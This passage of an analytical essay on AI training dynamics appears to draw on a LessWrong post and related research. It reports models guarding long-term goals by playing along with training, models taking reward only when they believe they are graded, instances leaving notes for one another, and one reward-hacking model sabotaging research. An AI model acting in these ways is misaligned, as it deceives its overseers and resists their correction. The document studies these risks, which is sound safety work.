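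If a person trained to stack bricks had values separate from his skills, he could protect his values by stacking as well as possible. Carlsmith finds it more plausible that he would come to love well-laid bricks. Carlsmith also reports a problem that Katja Grace pointed out to him. Once a model plays along with training, the content of its long-term goal no longer affects its reward, so training can change that goal freely. A model that wanted paperclips could end up wanting staples, or start seeking reward within the episode.

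A guarding model also uses some of its reasoning to check whether it is in training and whether it is time to act. It avoids a rare, large loss of reward but accepts a small one in many episodes. Whether training removes the habit then depends on how much of this small loss can persist.

For models in the near future, and only among the three types it discusses, the LessWrong post tentatively assigns these probabilities:

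- 55% to on-episode reward seekers
- 25% to beyond-episode reward seekers that guard their goal
- 20% to beyond-episode reward seekers that don't

The post favors the first type because near-future models probably won't guard their goals well, their idea of the self is probably very malleable, and some interaction between episodes seems likely. The other two figures correspond roughly to ways the argument could fail. A model that doesn't guard its goal could survive if training contained too few conflicts, while a model that guards its goal would have met conflicts and adapted. If the 20% came entirely from training with too few conflicts, the post's figures would imply about a 69% chance that conflicts lead to on-episode reward seeking when they occur. That overstates the effect of conflicts, because some models would become on-episode reward seekers for other reasons, such as speed pressure.

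### After the last conflict

If conflicts continue at a steady rate until training ends, the change each one causes doesn't have to last long to affect the final model. At one conflict per 100 gradient steps, the last one occurs only about 100 steps before the end. The change has to last longer if developers follow reinforcement learning with other training or keep updating the model after release.

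Backdoors often fade during such training, and a few opposing examples can remove them much faster. Whether a shortened horizon would also fade depends on what the later training contains. Training on ordinary tasks without conflicts doesn't directly push a model back toward a long horizon, but Grace's point about goals that don't affect reward applies to horizons too. An on-episode reward seeker has no reason to prevent a drift back toward a longer horizon, because small steps don't change what it does in the current episode. The LessWrong post adds that instances of a deployed model could encourage the drift by leaving notes for one another.

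Character training could reverse the change more directly. The post notes that developers try to give a model one stable identity across all its instances, as Anthropic does with Claude. Hao and Ho needed only 150 gradient steps to teach models to identify with their whole family. If a model's idea of itself is easy enough to change that rare conflicts can narrow it, character training would also broaden it easily. Hao and Ho did not test whether their changes survive further training.

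### One hundred conflicts, with and without a marker

The type of conflict can matter more than the number of conflicts, as a calculation with invented values shows. The run again has 10 million episodes in batches of 1,000, with 100 conflicts. In the marked scenario, all 100 are confession episodes that open with the same instruction. In the unmarked scenario, each conflict occurs in a different setting, such as a shared codebase or a budget negotiation, and no wording distinguishes it from ordinary tasks.

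Suppose that before training, the model gives up reward for its long-term goal in half of all conflicts, and that training on one conflict at that point lowers the log-odds of doing so by 0.1. A habit specific to that kind of conflict accounts for 0.09 of the drop, and a shorter horizon, which affects all kinds, accounts for 0.01. As the choice becomes more one-sided, the reward has less variation to select from, so each conflict's effect is multiplied by 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current probability of giving up reward. This factor is 1 when *p* is one half and close to 0 when *p* is near 0 or 1.

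The table shows *p* at the end of the run, without a pull and with the toy model's pull of *k* = 0.001 on both the habit and the horizon.

| Scenario and test | No pull | *k* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked, tested on confessions | 3% | 30% |
| Marked, tested on other conflicts | 41% | 48% |
| Unmarked, tested on conflicts in new settings | 28% | 48% |

In the marked scenario without a pull, the model has almost stopped sacrificing reward in confessions, but its horizon has hardly changed. Most of the change came from the habit, which left little for later conflicts to penalize. Developers who tested the model only on confessions would think they had solved the problem. In the unmarked scenario, each habit receives one push while the horizon receives all of them, so the same 100 conflicts move the horizon nearly three times as far. With the pull, the horizon changes little in either scenario.

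The marked result resembles the German answers that appeared only for Michael, but there the clean lists contradicted the general behavior. Ordinary episodes don't contradict a short horizon, so here the model learns the exception instead of a general short horizon only because the marker makes the exception easier to learn. Many other episodes that rewarded instances for helping one another would contradict a short horizon and make the model even more likely to learn the exception.

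Removing the marker may not be enough with a capable model. To give up reward for a later goal, the model has to notice that the two diverge, and that recognition can itself serve as a marker. The model could learn to take the reward whenever it notices a divergence and believes someone is grading. Its behavior would match or beat the unmarked row of the table, while its horizon stayed as long as before.

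The starting point matters as much as the marker. If the model initially gives up reward in 99.9% of conflicts, 4*p*(1 − *p*) is only 0.004, and *p* is still about 99.9% after 100 conflicts in both scenarios.

### Could a few episodes lengthen a horizon?

The argument applies whichever way training changes the model. If 100 episodes can shorten a model's horizon, a similar number that reward long-range behavior might lengthen it. Hao and Ho's experiments are consistent with this, since the same amount of training taught models to identify with either a single instance or their weights, with similar effects on what they protected.

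By definition, training can't directly reward a goal that lies beyond the episode. But when instances share a reward, the episode covers all of them, and the model might generalize further, to instances that don't share its reward. Meinke cites a model that was trained to hack rewards and then sabotaged research into reward hacking. He reads this as mild evidence that the model wanted to make rewards easier for its future instances to obtain, though the sabotage didn't help it in the current episode.

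Episodes that reward instances for helping one another could easily outnumber conflicts. If they made up 1% of the 10 million episodes, there would be 100,000 of them and only 100 conflicts. They would cancel out the conflicts if each pushed toward a longer horizon just one thousandth as hard as a conflict pushes toward a shorter one. An estimate of the effect of rare conflicts should therefore include the common episodes that push the other way.

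It is also unclear whether training starts from a long or a short horizon. The LessWrong post suggests that pretraining favors a broad self, because people usually refer to an AI by the name of the model and not as a particular instance. But in Hao and Ho's tests, the models identified an identical copy as themselves less than 1% of the time before the identity training.

Krueger and colleagues showed that a longer horizon can also come from outside the reward. They added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. The rewards stayed the same, but which learners were replaced depended on their results over a longer period. Many more learners then acted in ways that improved their later results. Developers who compare finished models and keep the most successful may apply a similar pressure, even if every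 episode rewards only short-term results.

The researchers tried a remedy they called context swapping, which moved the learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier investments. It worked in their simple tests but not in a simulation of news recommendation. For language models, a similar measure would keep instances from benefiting from one another's work, which is hard to combine with training them to cooperate.
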